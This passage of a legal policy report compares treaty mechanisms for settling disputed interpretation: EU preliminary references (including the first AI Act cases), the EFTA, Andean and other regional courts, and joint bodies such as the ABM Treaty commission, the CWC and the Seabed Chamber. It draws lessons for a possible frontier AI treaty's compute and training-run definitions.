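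| Procedure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References, general average | 16.7 | 17.3 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Expedited | 10.7 | 7.4 | none | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Urgent | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The urgent procedure is for fields such as asylum, child custody and criminal justice, where a person may be in detention while the judges deliberate. It saves time mainly by restricting the written stage, in which only the parties, the referring court's own government and the EU institutions concerned can submit observations. Other governments have to wait for the hearing. In 2025 the Court had 32 requests for the urgent procedure, of which it granted four and refused 11. Most of the others needed no decision because the national court withdrew the request or the case ended first.

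A question about training compute would not qualify for the urgent procedure. The national court would have to request the expedited procedure instead, which is open to any field but took 7.4 months on average in 2025. In that time, the cluster of 10,000 H100 chips from the earlier example could perform nearly 100 times the hypothetical limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Courts also use the procedure unevenly. In 2025, Italian courts sent 110 references, French courts sent 17, and a court in London sent one under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal. Half of the Italian references arrived in February, and Gaudissart traces much of the Italian total to disputes over which countries the government can safely return asylum seekers to. The Court of Justice can clarify only what national courts choose to ask, so a question that matters in one country may reach it from another, or not at all.

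### Sharing the work with the General Court

Until October 2024, the Court of Justice answered every reference itself. The General Court now answers those that fall entirely within six fields: value added tax, excise duties, the customs code, the tariff classification of goods, compensation for delayed or stranded passengers, and trading in greenhouse gas allowances. All references still go first to the Court of Justice, which sorts them and keeps any that raise wider issues, such as fundamental rights. The General Court can send a case back if the case requires a decision of principle. In exceptional cases, the Court of Justice can review the General Court's answer.

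The main argument for the transfer is capacity. The General Court has two judges for each member state, while the Court of Justice has one. The chosen fields are also technical and already have a large body of case law. A customs classification question, for example, rarely needs the judges who decide constitutional disputes.

Bobek, who had left the Court by then, criticised the plan in *Preliminary Rulings before the General Court* (2023). A list of subjects is a poor guide to how important a case will be. For example, a claim about a delayed flight can depend on how broadly to read an exception, a question that arises throughout EU law. If two courts answer such questions, their interpretations may diverge.

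The first results suggest modest relief for the Court of Justice. The 65 transferred requests made up about a tenth of the 645 that arrived in 2025, and the average wait for an answer from the Court of Justice fell by less than two weeks. There is also a risk that the two courts will diverge. The General Court had ruled that an air traffic management decision could excuse an airline from paying compensation, whatever the reason for the decision. NOVA Consumer Lab reports that the Court of Justice reviewed and rejected that answer on 8 October 2026, holding that national courts must examine the reason. The safeguard worked, but it required two EU courts to rule on the same question.

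### Restricted versions for sensitive subjects

Governments have sometimes restricted access to this procedure. The Treaty of Amsterdam, in force from 1999, let the Court of Justice rule on immigration and policing for the first time, but only through narrower versions of the procedure.

Under Article 68 of the old EC Treaty, which covered asylum, immigration and cross-border civil cases, only courts of last instance could refer questions to the Court of Justice. An asylum seeker might therefore have to lose in one or two lower courts before any judge could ask the Court what an EU rule meant. The article also allowed the Commission, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) or any single government to request an interpretation without a pending case. To protect legal certainty, the Court's answer could not affect judgments already final. The Court had no jurisdiction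 over certain border measures concerning law and order or internal security.

Article 35 of the old *EU Treaty*, on police and criminal justice, went further and let each state decide whether its courts could refer questions at all. A state that accepted the procedure could open it to all its courts or only to those of last instance. Germany and Italy chose the first option and Spain the second, while Ireland, Denmark and the United Kingdom never accepted. Every government could still submit observations, so the Irish government could argue for a particular answer to an Italian court's question. The Court could not review police operations. Disputes between states over the meaning of a measure followed a separate route, in which the Council had six months to settle the matter before the Court could rule.

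The Lisbon Treaty ended Article 68 in December 2009, and the limits in Article 35 lapsed for older measures five years later. These clauses secured the agreement of governments that would probably have refused the full procedure, but they made interpretation slower and less uniform.

One large area, the common foreign and security policy, is still excluded. But the Court held in *Rosneft* (2017) that national courts could ask it about the validity of sanctions against named people and companies, and its 2025 tables list nine references in the field. A government that negotiates a security exception for an AI treaty can expect disputes about what the exception covers.

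### The first references on the AI Act

The Sofia District Court has asked the Court of Justice to interpret the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The case, C-806/24, began when the phone company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the customer relies on Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI. He argues that it applies because software calculated what he owed.

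*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists the 17 questions that the Bulgarian court sent in November 2024. The court asked whether a customer may learn which algorithm produced an invoice, whether a court can demand the source code, and whether a human judge must be able to review the result. It also asked whether companies must involve lawyers of high moral standards when they use such systems. About half of the questions do not mention the AI Act and concern consumer law, such as the fee for ending a contract early.

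The reference has two weaknesses. Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk AI systems, and software that adds up phone bills is unlikely to be high-risk and may not be AI at all. The article was also due to apply only from 2 August 2026, more than twenty months after the Bulgarian court made the reference. The Court of Justice does not answer hypothetical questions, so it could dispose of the case without explaining much about the AI Act.

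Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, described C-806/24 as still awaiting a decision in May 2026. The same Bulgarian court made a second request in a case between the same parties, which the Court of Justice rejected as manifestly inadmissible five months later, on 18 December 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the request lacked sufficient information on why the Bulgarian court needed an answer and how the EU rules related to Bulgarian law.

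In case C-245/25, a dispute between two insurance companies, the Sofia court wants to rely on an expert's report. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) explains that the expert used software that simulates a road accident from data he enters. The Sofia court sent the EU's top court ten questions, including whether such software is a high-risk AI system and how much of its working the expert must explain. It also asked whether a court may refer a question about a regulation that has entered into force but does not yet apply. In one question, it oddly cited the EU's ban on cartels. *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a page on the reference-tracking site EU Law Radar, still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

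In the question about high-risk systems, as in the invented dispute over "training", text and purpose point to different answers. The Act's list covers AI used by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar observes that an expert is not a judicial authority, so the list, read literally, does not cover the expert's software. But the Act classifies these systems as high-risk because of possible bias, error and opacity, and those dangers are the same whoever runs the program. The site suggests borrowing a test from *SCHUFA* (2023), a data-protection case about credit scores, and asking whether the court draws strongly on the software's output. This test would serve the Act's purpose better, but it departs somewhat from the list's wording.

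Smith thinks neither reference can succeed on Article 86, at least for now. But if the Court of Justice accepts questions about rules that do not yet apply, national courts could resolve some disputes before companies build their systems around the wrong reading. That would be useful for any AI agreement with a long transition period.

Neither case concerns the most capable models. A dispute over those models would probably take another route, because the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the extra duties that depend on training compute. A developer that disagreed with how the Commission counted FLOP would challenge the decision directly in the General Court. A national court could still refer the question if it came up in, say, a contract case between two companies.

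### International agreements as EU law

A national court can also ask the Court of Justice to interpret an agreement between the EU and other countries. In *Haegeman* (1974), a Belgian company disputed a charge on Greek wine it had imported. Greece had not yet joined the European Community, the EU's predecessor, but had an association agreement with it, and a Brussels court asked what the agreement meant. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the agreement because the Council had concluded it through an act of its own, and the reference procedure covers acts of the Community's institutions. The Court also reasoned that the agreement, once in force, was an integral part of Community law. In *Sevince* (1990), it took the same approach to decisions of a council that the Community and Turkey had set up under their association agreement.

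The Council of Europe's AI convention should fall under this rule once it enters into force, because the EU has ratified it. A French court could then ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg when an AI system has "substantially informed" a decision. As a single party to the convention, the EU would need one definition that applied in both France and Germany.

A frontier AI treaty could reach the Court of Justice in the same way if the EU joined it, unless the treaty fell under the EU's foreign and security policy. But the Court's answer would settle the treaty's meaning only within the EU. In 1974 a Greek court was still free to interpret the association agreement differently, and American and Chinese courts could do the same with an AI treaty.

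## Has the reference procedure worked outside the European Union?

Several other groups of states have copied the EU's procedure, with very uneven results. In *Transplanting the European Court of Justice*, Alter, Helfer and Saldías (2011) count eleven courts modelled on the EU's. One has answered more than a thousand questions, while others waited ten years or more for their first. Where the procedure has caught on, it has often done so in only one field, most commonly trade marks.

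The table compares five such courts with the European Court of Human Rights, which has had a similar procedure since 2018 under Protocol 16 to the European Convention on Human Rights. The EFTA Court (2025) publishes a count of its cases, and Helfer and Alter (2009), in *The Andean Tribunal of Justice and Its Interlocutors*, counted the Andean rulings.

| Answering body | Who may ask | Must they ask? | Does the answer bind? | Use |
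|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFTA Court | Courts and tribunals in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | No | No | 195 cases, 1994 to 1 June 2025 |
| Andean Tribunal | National courts and, since 2007, Colombia's intellectual property agency | Courts of last instance | Yes | 1,338 rulings, 1987 to 2007 |
| Benelux Court | Courts in Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | Courts of last instance, with exceptions | Yes | A handful of cases in a typical year |
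| East African Court | Courts and tribunals of the member states | Yes, if they need the answer | Yes | First reference in 2014, 13 years after the court opened |
| Caribbean Court | Courts and tribunals of the member states | Yes, if they need the answer | Yes | None in its first decade, 2005 to 2015 |
| European Court of Human Rights (Protocol 16) | Highest courts chosen by their own state | No | No | Seven opinions, August 2018 to December 2023 |

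### The EFTA Court

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are not EU members but take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. The agreement's negotiators first planned a court shared with EU judges. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the plan in 1991, partly because courts in the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries would have received only advisory answers, which it considered unacceptable for a court whose judgments are supposed to bind. The EFTA countries then set up their own court, which gives only *advisory opinions*, legal answers that do not formally bind whoever asked.

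Any court or tribunal in the three countries may ask the EFTA Court what EEA law means, but none is required to. *Protocol 34* to the EEA Agreement also lets their courts ask the EU's Court of Justice about rules that match EU law, but only if their own government opts in. No government has done so.

National courts ask the EFTA Court for advisory opinions even without a duty to do so. By June 2025, Norwegian courts had sent it 93 requests, Icelandic courts 46, and courts in Liechtenstein, which has only about 40,000 inhabitants, 51. The other five came from Finland and Sweden, which joined the EU in 1995. Isaksen (2026), in *Advisory opinion cases at the EFTA Court*, finds that requests averaged fewer than five a year before 2015 and reached 12 or 13 in each year from 2023 to 2025.

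The EFTA Court is also faster than its EU counterpart. Until 2025 it prepared a report before each hearing, which took four to six weeks to draft, revise and translate. It now publishes a short note instead. Isaksen, a legal adviser at the authority that enforces the EEA Agreement in the three countries, calculates that the first ten cases under the new system took about eight months on average, compared with about 11 in 2022 and 2023. Ten cases are too few to prove much, and the court held no hearing in two of them. But even the old average was well below the EU's 16.9 months. The EFTA Court can answer each request sooner because it receives about a dozen a year, while the EU court receives hundreds.

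Some questions come from bodies other than ordinary courts. *References to the Court of Justice of the European Free Trade Association States*, a British government list for 2016, includes a reference from Norway's Board of Appeal for Industrial Property Rights, which reviews decisions of the patent office. In that case, the city of Oslo wanted to register works by the sculptor Gustav Vigeland as trade marks because their copyright was running out. The EFTA Court accepted and answered the Board's questions.

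Norway's Supreme Court gives the EFTA Court's advisory opinions considerable weight but doesn't consider itself bound by them. In a 2013 case about pay and conditions for workers posted to Norwegian shipyards, it openly disagreed with part of that court's advice.

A worse failure occurred because nobody asked the EFTA Court whether Norway's welfare rules complied with EEA law. For years the country's welfare agency, NAV, stopped benefits for people who stayed in other EEA countries without permission, and courts convicted dozens of them of fraud. The Supreme Court gave the final judgment in one of these cases. After the scandal broke in 2019, a review commission reopened that case, and the Supreme Court sent the EFTA Court a long request covering every relevant point of EEA law. The EFTA Court concluded that the Norwegian rules were incompatible with EEA law, and the Supreme Court acquitted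 the defendant. Norway's Social Security Tribunal then made its first request to the EFTA Court, followed by three more.

The procedure had been available throughout, but it depends on somebody doubting the national reading. The agency, the prosecutors and the judges had all made the same mistake. A regulator in country B that was sure data generation didn't count as training would have no reason to ask, and neither would a developer that benefited from the regulator's view.

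### The Andean Tribunal

The Andean Tribunal of Justice in Quito interprets the law shared by Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, and did so for Venezuela until it left the Andean Community in 2006. Members of the EU's Court of Justice advised the officials who drafted the Tribunal's treaty, and its reference procedure is almost a copy of the EU's. The main difference on paper is that the Tribunal's answers are more strictly limited. It may define the content and scope of an Andean rule but not judge the facts, though since 1996 it has been allowed to refer to them when the interpretation requires it.

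Helfer and Alter coded every publicly available preliminary ruling the Tribunal issued from 1987 to 2007. Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich (2009), in *Islands of Effective International Adjudication*, combined these data with archival research and interviews with more than forty judges, officials, lawyers and industry representatives in Bogotá, Lima and Quito. They began with low expectations because the Andean countries had experienced decades of economic and political instability and had never had strong national courts. They found that the Tribunal was the third most active international court in the world.

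A few courts requested most of the rulings. Colombian courts requested 860 of the 1,338, Ecuadorian courts 353, Peruvian courts 122, Venezuelan courts two and Bolivian courts one. A single chamber of Colombia's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, requested 845, or 63 per cent of the five-country total. In Peru, one chamber of the Supreme Court requested 117 of the 122.

The subject matter was just as narrow. Intellectual property accounted for 1,303 of the rulings, and 1,165 of those concerned trade marks. Of the other 35, 16 were about one programme for refunding value added tax, and ten of those came from a single company. The EU's Court of Justice had a much broader caseload at about the same age. Of its 1,808 preliminary rulings between 1959 and 1984, the largest group, on agriculture, made up only 32 per cent.

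### Why trade marks?

Helfer and Alter trace the pattern to the national agencies that register trade marks and patents. In the early 1990s the Andean governments rewrote their common rules on intellectual property. They also created or rebuilt the agencies, with money and training from the World Bank and other international lenders. The agencies applied Andean law directly, so when a company sued over a rejected trade mark, the case usually depended on the meaning of an Andean rule. About 96 per cent of all the rulings began as challenges to an agency's registration decision.

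The agency was the defendant in such a case, so it could suggest questions to the national judge and defend its reading before the Tribunal. It also used the Tribunal's answers. A member of the administrative tribunal at INDECOPI, the Peruvian agency, told the researchers that the agency applied new rulings as soon as they arrived. Colombia's agency published a handbook of its standards full of quotations from the rulings, including some that courts in other Andean countries had requested. In the invented dispute, country A would likewise need B's regulator to follow an answer to a question from A's court.

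The agencies influenced the Tribunal in turn. Companies with similar trade marks sometimes agree that both may use them, and authorities in the United States and Mexico largely defer to such agreements. INDECOPI and the Colombian agency also had a duty to protect consumers and refused to register marks that might confuse them, whatever the companies had agreed. The Tribunal adopted this approach, and in 2004 the Council of State applied it to reject an agreement between Starbucks and Mars.

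National judges contributed much less. Members of the Council of State admitted that they mostly summarised the lawyers' arguments instead of drafting specific questions. They liked abstract answers, which left them free to decide how the law applied. Courts repeatedly asked about the same provisions, and the Tribunal sometimes pasted in paragraphs from its earlier rulings. The EU's Court of Justice excuses courts of last instance from asking about points it has already settled, but the Tribunal did not adopt such an exception until 2023. The total of 1,338 therefore overstates how many separate problems the Tribunal resolved.

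### How national judges started to ask

The Tribunal opened in 1984 and issued only 32 preliminary rulings in its first decade. The first reference came from Colombia in 1987, after the local agency refused to register Volvo's trade mark. Volvo's lawyer, Germán Cavelier, argued that the Council of State had to refer the case and hinted that Colombia could face a complaint if the Council didn't. He also spoke to former judges, who lobbied their successors.

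Ecuador's courts began to refer questions regularly only after a dispute between Procter & Gamble and a local manufacturer. An appeal court refused to refer a question, arguing that the losing party could still appeal to the Supreme Court. Procter & Gamble complained to the Andean General Secretariat, which supervises the member states. In 1998 the Secretariat decided that the appeal court had to refer the question, because the Supreme Court heard such appeals only in exceptional circumstances. The Supreme Court agreed the following year.

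Peru resisted longest. Its Supreme Court refused to refer questions to the Tribunal because it thought that applying the answers would threaten the independence of Peruvian judges, and it kept refusing after the Secretariat found Peru in breach of the treaty in 2000. The Peruvian government disagreed with the court and supported a second complaint. After a second finding of breach in 2003, Andean officials met the judges and helped organise a conference, where they explained how to make a reference. Regular references began in 2005. A Supreme Court judge, Elcira Vásquez Cortez, said that none of her colleagues had ever consulted the Tribunal, and that they had thought it had nothing to do with national courts.

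INDECOPI had tried to bypass the courts in 1999 or 2000 by sending a question directly to the Tribunal, which rejected it because only "national judges" could refer questions. In 2007 the Tribunal accepted a direct question from the Colombian agency, interpreting "national judges" to include other bodies that perform judicial functions under national law. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, has refused questions from the Greek and Spanish competition authorities. Under the Andean interpretation, an AI regulator could ask what "training run" means before ordering anyone to stop, at least if it was ruling on a dispute rather than planning its policy.

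The history supports Helfer and Alter's emphasis on agencies, but it also shows that an agency is not enough. Peru created INDECOPI in 1992, but for more than a decade its Supreme Court blocked references that the agency wanted. Venezuela's agency, according to its former lawyer, cited the Tribunal in hundreds of decisions, but no Venezuelan court referred a registration dispute. Helfer and Alter attribute this to President Hugo Chávez's interference with the judiciary, which made it risky for a judge to consult a court that the government didn't control. In Bolivia, few people sought trade marks, the agency lacked money and trained staff, and governments kept replacing the Supreme Court's judges. The evidence on Venezuela and Bolivia is thinner because most of the interviews took place in the capitals of the three countries whose courts did refer disputes.

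### The quieter courts

The duty to refer questions to the Benelux Court is much like the EU's, except that a court of last instance can also skip the reference if the case is particularly urgent. In the Benelux Court's best-known early case, a 1975 trade mark dispute, the maker of a Dutch gin called Claeryn objected to a detergent called Klarein, which sounds the same in Dutch. The court accepted that people might enjoy the gin less if its name made them think of cleaning products. Since June 2018, companies have been able to challenge decisions of the Benelux trade mark office directly in this court, so those disputes no longer need a reference.

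The East African Community's treaty requires a national court to refer a question to the East African Court of Justice if it needs the answer. The first reference came from Uganda's High Court in 2014, in Tom Kyahurwenda's suit against the Ugandan government. Cuyvers (2017) notes in *Preliminary References under EU Law* that the East African Court borrowed the EU's test for deciding which bodies may refer. He suggests widening the test to include customary systems for settling disputes, and perhaps arbitrators. That might help eventually, but ordinary courts already had the right to refer and hardly used it.

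The Caribbean Court of Justice has a nearly identical clause and received even fewer references under it. Both courts let private people sue governments directly, although in the Caribbean they first need the court's permission. In 2013 the Caribbean Court awarded damages to Shanique Myrie, a Jamaican traveller whom Barbados had searched and turned away at the airport, without a reference from any national court.

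Somssich, in *The Preliminary Ruling Procedure in a Nearly Six Decades Perspective*, calls the Protocol 16 procedure very similar to the EU's, but it is more selective by design. Only designated highest courts can use it, and a panel of five judges can turn a request down. France's Court of Cassation made the first request in October 2018, about children born to surrogate mothers abroad. The human rights court answered in six months, advising that France had to offer some way to recognise the intended mother as a legal parent but could choose which. Limiting requests to the highest courts keeps the caseload small, but it excludes the lower courts, which have made most of the references in the EU. Somssich reports that the EU's Court of Justice had received 10,149 references by the end of 2017, and that only 2,976 of them came from supreme courts.

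### What separates the busy courts from the idle ones?

Neither a formal duty to refer nor binding answers explains the difference. The EFTA Court receives a steady flow of questions even though national courts have no formal duty to refer them and its answers are only advisory. The East African and Caribbean treaties impose a duty, but national judges have mostly ignored it. The duty mattered in Ecuador and Peru because a company could complain to a supervisor when a judge refused to refer a question.

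Strong national legal systems help, but the Andean Tribunal became busy without them. Helfer and colleagues cite a World Bank study that placed the Andean countries in the bottom quarter of all states for the rule of law.

The busy courts seem to share a regular supply of disputes under detailed common rules, brought by people who can afford lawyers. Helfer and colleagues make a similar point about the rest of Andean law. Its tariff and customs rules are vaguer and full of exceptions, partly because the member states trade mostly with other countries. The Tribunal reads these rules narrowly and, most importantly, no professional group has an interest in enforcing them. In Europe, networks of lawyers and judges campaigned for the Court of Justice. Opinio Juris' *Introduction to Symposium on Transplanting International Courts* (2018) describes such movements as absent or poorly organised in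 the Andes and elsewhere.

Direct access to the regional court probably matters too. An East African who can sue there has little reason to persuade a national judge to refer a question. With so few regional courts to compare, nobody can tell how much of the shortage of references this explains.

A frontier AI treaty could have detailed rules and developers rich enough to litigate them, but it would not produce thousands of routine decisions a year, as a trade mark office does. Judges and lawyers would therefore have little chance to get used to the procedure, and the first dispute ever referred might be an urgent one.

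### When governments answer: NAFTA and the USMCA

Article 2020 of NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States, gave the three countries' ministers the job of answering questions about the agreement's interpretation or application that arose before a national court or agency. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, keeps the procedure in Article 31.20.

A court cannot send its question directly to the Free Trade Commission, which consists of ministers from the three governments or their representatives. If the court asks a government for its views, or a government decides that the case merits its intervention, that government must notify the other two. The commission then tries to agree on a response as quickly as possible. The government of the country where the case is pending submits any agreed interpretation to the court. If the commission cannot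 agree, each government may submit its own view.

In the invented dispute, A's judge would ask A's government what "training run" means, and A's ministers would discuss it with B's. An agreed answer would carry great weight as an authentic interpretation. But the ministers would probably disagree for the same reasons as their regulators, and the judge would receive two incompatible briefs. Unless national law required it, the judge would not have to pause the case during the ministers' discussions or follow even an agreed interpretation.

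There is little public evidence that the procedure has been used. One reason is that NAFTA and its implementing laws kept most questions about the agreement's meaning out of national courts. Article 2021 barred each country from letting people sue in its courts over another member's breach of the agreement, and the American implementing statute went further and prevented private parties from relying on NAFTA to challenge government action. The USMCA and its American statute have similar rules.

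### When a legislature answers: Hong Kong

Hong Kong's courts also refer questions to a political body, though not under a treaty. The Basic Law, a Chinese statute that serves as the territory's constitution, gives the final power to interpret it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Under Article 158, Hong Kong's courts may interpret the Basic Law when they decide cases. But if the outcome depends on a provision about the central government's responsibilities or its relationship with Hong Kong, the court must seek an interpretation from the Standing Committee, through the Court of Final Appeal, before it gives a final judgment. The courts must follow that interpretation, but it cannot change judgments they have already given.

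The Court of Final Appeal made its first such request in 2011, in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v FG Hemisphere Associates*. An American investment fund had bought the right to collect a debt that Congo owed to a Yugoslav engineering company. The fund tried to seize about 100 million dollars that Chinese state companies were due to pay Congo for mining rights. Congo claimed immunity as a sovereign state. China recognised complete immunity for foreign states, but before 1997 Hong Kong's courts had applied a common-law rule that made an exception for commercial dealings.

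The judges held on 8 June, by three votes to two, that Hong Kong could not have a different rule on immunity from the rest of China. Their judgment was provisional because the case involved foreign affairs and so required a reference. They sent four questions to the Standing Committee in Beijing, which confirmed the majority's view on 26 August. The court made its judgment final on 8 September. The two dissenting judges would have kept the commercial exception and thought no reference was needed.

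The answer arrived in eleven weeks, much faster than a normal reference in Luxembourg. The case is weak evidence that judges and a political body can cooperate, since the court's majority had already proposed the answer that Beijing gave. The procedure faced a harder test in 1999, after the Court of Final Appeal decided a case about mainland children's right to live in Hong Kong without making a reference. Its ruling would have let many more people settle there. Hong Kong's government itself asked the Standing Committee in Beijing to interpret the law, and the Committee replaced the court's interpretation and declared that the court should have asked first. The people who had won the case kept their rights, as Article 158 requires.

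The Standing Committee has interpreted the Basic Law five times, but only once, in 2011, at a court's request. In November 2016, it issued an interpretation on legislators' oaths while a Hong Kong judge was still considering whether two legislators had lost their seats. Eight days later, the judge ruled against them and wrote that he would have reached the same result without the interpretation.

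## How do treaties settle meaning when national courts cannot refer questions?

Most treaties do not let national judges refer questions of interpretation to anyone. Instead, they leave disputed wording to the member governments, to an organisation that the treaty set up, or to an international court that hears only states and a few authorised bodies. NAFTA was unusual in requiring its commission of ministers to consider questions of interpretation from national cases. The other procedures have settled some disputes, but powerful governments have often kept the questions they cared about most out of them.

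### A joint commission: the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles, because each government expected the other to answer a good defence by building more missiles. The treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two governments discussed doubts about compliance in private. The commission had no neutral members and took no majority votes, so it could settle a question only if both governments agreed on the answer. They sometimes did, as in 1978, when the commission agreed on what counted as testing equipment "in an ABM mode" after the United States had complained about tests of a Soviet air-defence radar.

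A bigger disagreement followed President Reagan's 1983 announcement that the United States would work on a nationwide missile defence. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) included research on lasers and other weapons that might be based in space. Article V of the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers. But an attached text, Agreed Statement D, dealt separately with future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. According to a summary of the treaty by NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the two governments had to discuss specific limits on such systems in the commission if anyone created them.

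On the narrow reading, which permitted less, Article V covered every technology. A laser in space counted as a space-based ABM system, so neither side could test one. Either side could develop and test a fixed laser on land, but Statement D barred deployment without a further agreement. On the broad reading, Article V covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. Statement D alone governed lasers, and it restricted only their deployment, so the United States could test them in space.

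American officials had described the treaty to Congress and to allies in narrow terms until 6 October 1985, when Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, stated the broad reading in a television interview. McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan that officials had found the new reading while examining the treaty and its negotiating record to establish the boundaries of the SDI programme.

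The legal arguments were closer than this history suggests. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a secret memo written the day after the interview, Reagan's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, called the question legally ambiguous. Both governments accepted that "creating" a system could include developing and testing it, which helped the broad reading. So did the negotiating record, which showed that the Americans had asked for strict controls on futuristic systems but the Soviets had reluctantly accepted only a limit on deployment. By 1985 the two governments had more or less swapped positions. A 1987 paper, also titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation* and among the CIA's released files, adds that Statement D would have been superfluous if the main articles already covered future technologies.

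Supporters of the narrow reading could answer that Statement D begins by giving its purpose, which was to ensure that the parties kept their existing promise not to deploy such systems, so some repetition is unsurprising. The treaty also defined an ABM system by its function, and listed missiles, launchers and radars only as what such a system "currently" consisted of. The narrow reading seems to fit the text better. The broad one would have banned testing an interceptor missile in space but allowed testing a laser that did the same job from the same orbit.

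Nitze also had the practical objection that reading Statement D in isolation would make it harder for the United States to challenge the Soviet Union for reading another agreed statement the same way. The United States was accusing the Soviets of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. That accusation depended on the intent of the treaty as a whole, while the Soviets relied on the literal words of the other statement, which allowed large radars for tracking objects in space.

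The Soviet government, most of the American negotiators and many members of Congress held the narrow reading. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles*, which argued for easing the restrictions, the Reagan and Bush administrations held the broad reading, and the American and Soviet governments were still arguing about it in arms talks after Reagan left office.

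No interpreter ever resolved the dispute. In the White House's *NSDD 192*, a directive of October 1985, Reagan called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within its existing plans, which complied with the narrow one, and declared the question moot. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, complaining that engineers had redesigned one space test, originally an interception, "to miss" in order to comply with the narrow reading. He was ready to consult Congress and the allies about adopting the broad reading, but saw no need for "haggling with the Soviets". Congress then restricted SDI money to tests that fitted the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

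Later negotiators tried to prevent a similar dispute by setting numerical limits. In 1997 American and Russian officials agreed on a line between the defences that the treaty limited and defences against shorter-range missiles, which it allowed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second were allowed if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors were subject to some shared restrictions, but each country still had to decide for itself whether its own system complied. The numbers settled the easier cases, but the agreements never entered into force.

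### An organisation with a route to court: the Chemical Weapons Convention

A permanent organisation in The Hague applies the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the MIRI draft borrowed its procedure for clarifying suspicious activity. Article XIV covers disputes between states, or between a state and the organisation, about how to interpret or apply the convention. The parties must first consult each other. They can negotiate, turn to the organisation's own bodies or, if both sides agree, take the case to the International Court of Justice.

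The organisation's 41-state Executive Council can offer to mediate, urge the parties to start a procedure of their choice and recommend a time limit for it, but it can't impose an interpretation. The Conference of all the parties can also consider the dispute and set up a body to help. The Council and the Conference can each ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. No state or organ of the organisation has taken a question to the Court by either route.

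Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention have voted on a disputed interpretation of the treaty. The convention allows some uses of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether police could lawfully use such chemicals. In December 2021 the member states voted by 85 to 10, with Russia against, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the law-enforcement exception.

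The vote gave the organisation a position after 19 years. The Conference normally works by consensus but can decide matters of substance by two-thirds of those voting, so the opponents could not block the decision. They can still argue that it does not bind them as an interpretation, because not every party agreed to it. Under a frontier AI treaty, a majority could likewise declare that generating data counts as training, and country B could still disagree.

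### A court attached to an agency: the Seabed Disputes Chamber

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining in the deep seabed beyond national waters. Eleven judges from the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg form a Seabed Disputes Chamber, which handles legal questions about this mining. The Authority's Assembly and Council can ask the chamber for advisory opinions, which it must give "as a matter of urgency".

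The International Seabed Authority has asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion once. A company needs a state to sponsor it before it can mine the international seabed. In 2010 the Pacific island of Nauru was sponsoring a company and wanted to know what it would owe if the company damaged the environment. A large claim could have bankrupted the country, which had about 10,000 people. Nauru drafted detailed questions, but the Authority's Council replaced them with three more general ones about a sponsor's duties, its liability and the measures it must take. The Council sent these in May 2010, and the chamber answered just under nine months later, on 1 February 2011.

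In a unanimous opinion, the chamber held that a sponsoring state must take all reasonable steps to make its company comply, including passing suitable laws, but does not have to guarantee that the company will. The state also has some duties of its own, such as following a precautionary approach. It is liable if it fails in any of these duties and damage results. The chamber refused to lower the standard for developing countries, because companies might then register in whichever state supervised them least.

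Although the opinion was not binding, it was effective. The Authority approved the Nauruan company's exploration plan that July, and Nauru and Tonga later passed seabed mining laws. But conditions were unusually good because the Council wanted the answer, nobody had started mining, and no powerful state stood to lose a project. It would be harder to settle a question about an AI training run already under way with a non-binding opinion.

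The Convention on the Law of the Sea also has a procedure that closely resembles a preliminary reference. If the Authority and a mining company disagree about their contract, either can take the case to commercial arbitration. The arbitrators may interpret the contract but not the convention. If their decision depends on the meaning of the convention's seabed rules, they must refer that question to the chamber and follow its ruling in their award. Nobody appears to have used this procedure yet, but it shows that states have been willing to accept a binding reference in a worldwide treaty, at least for contract disputes in an industry that barely existed.

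### The members' own reading: the World Trade Organization

Article IX:2 of the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets WTO members adopt an interpretation that binds all of them. They need a three-fourths majority of all members, not just those voting, which is 125 of 166. They may not use an interpretation to get around the rules for amending the agreements.

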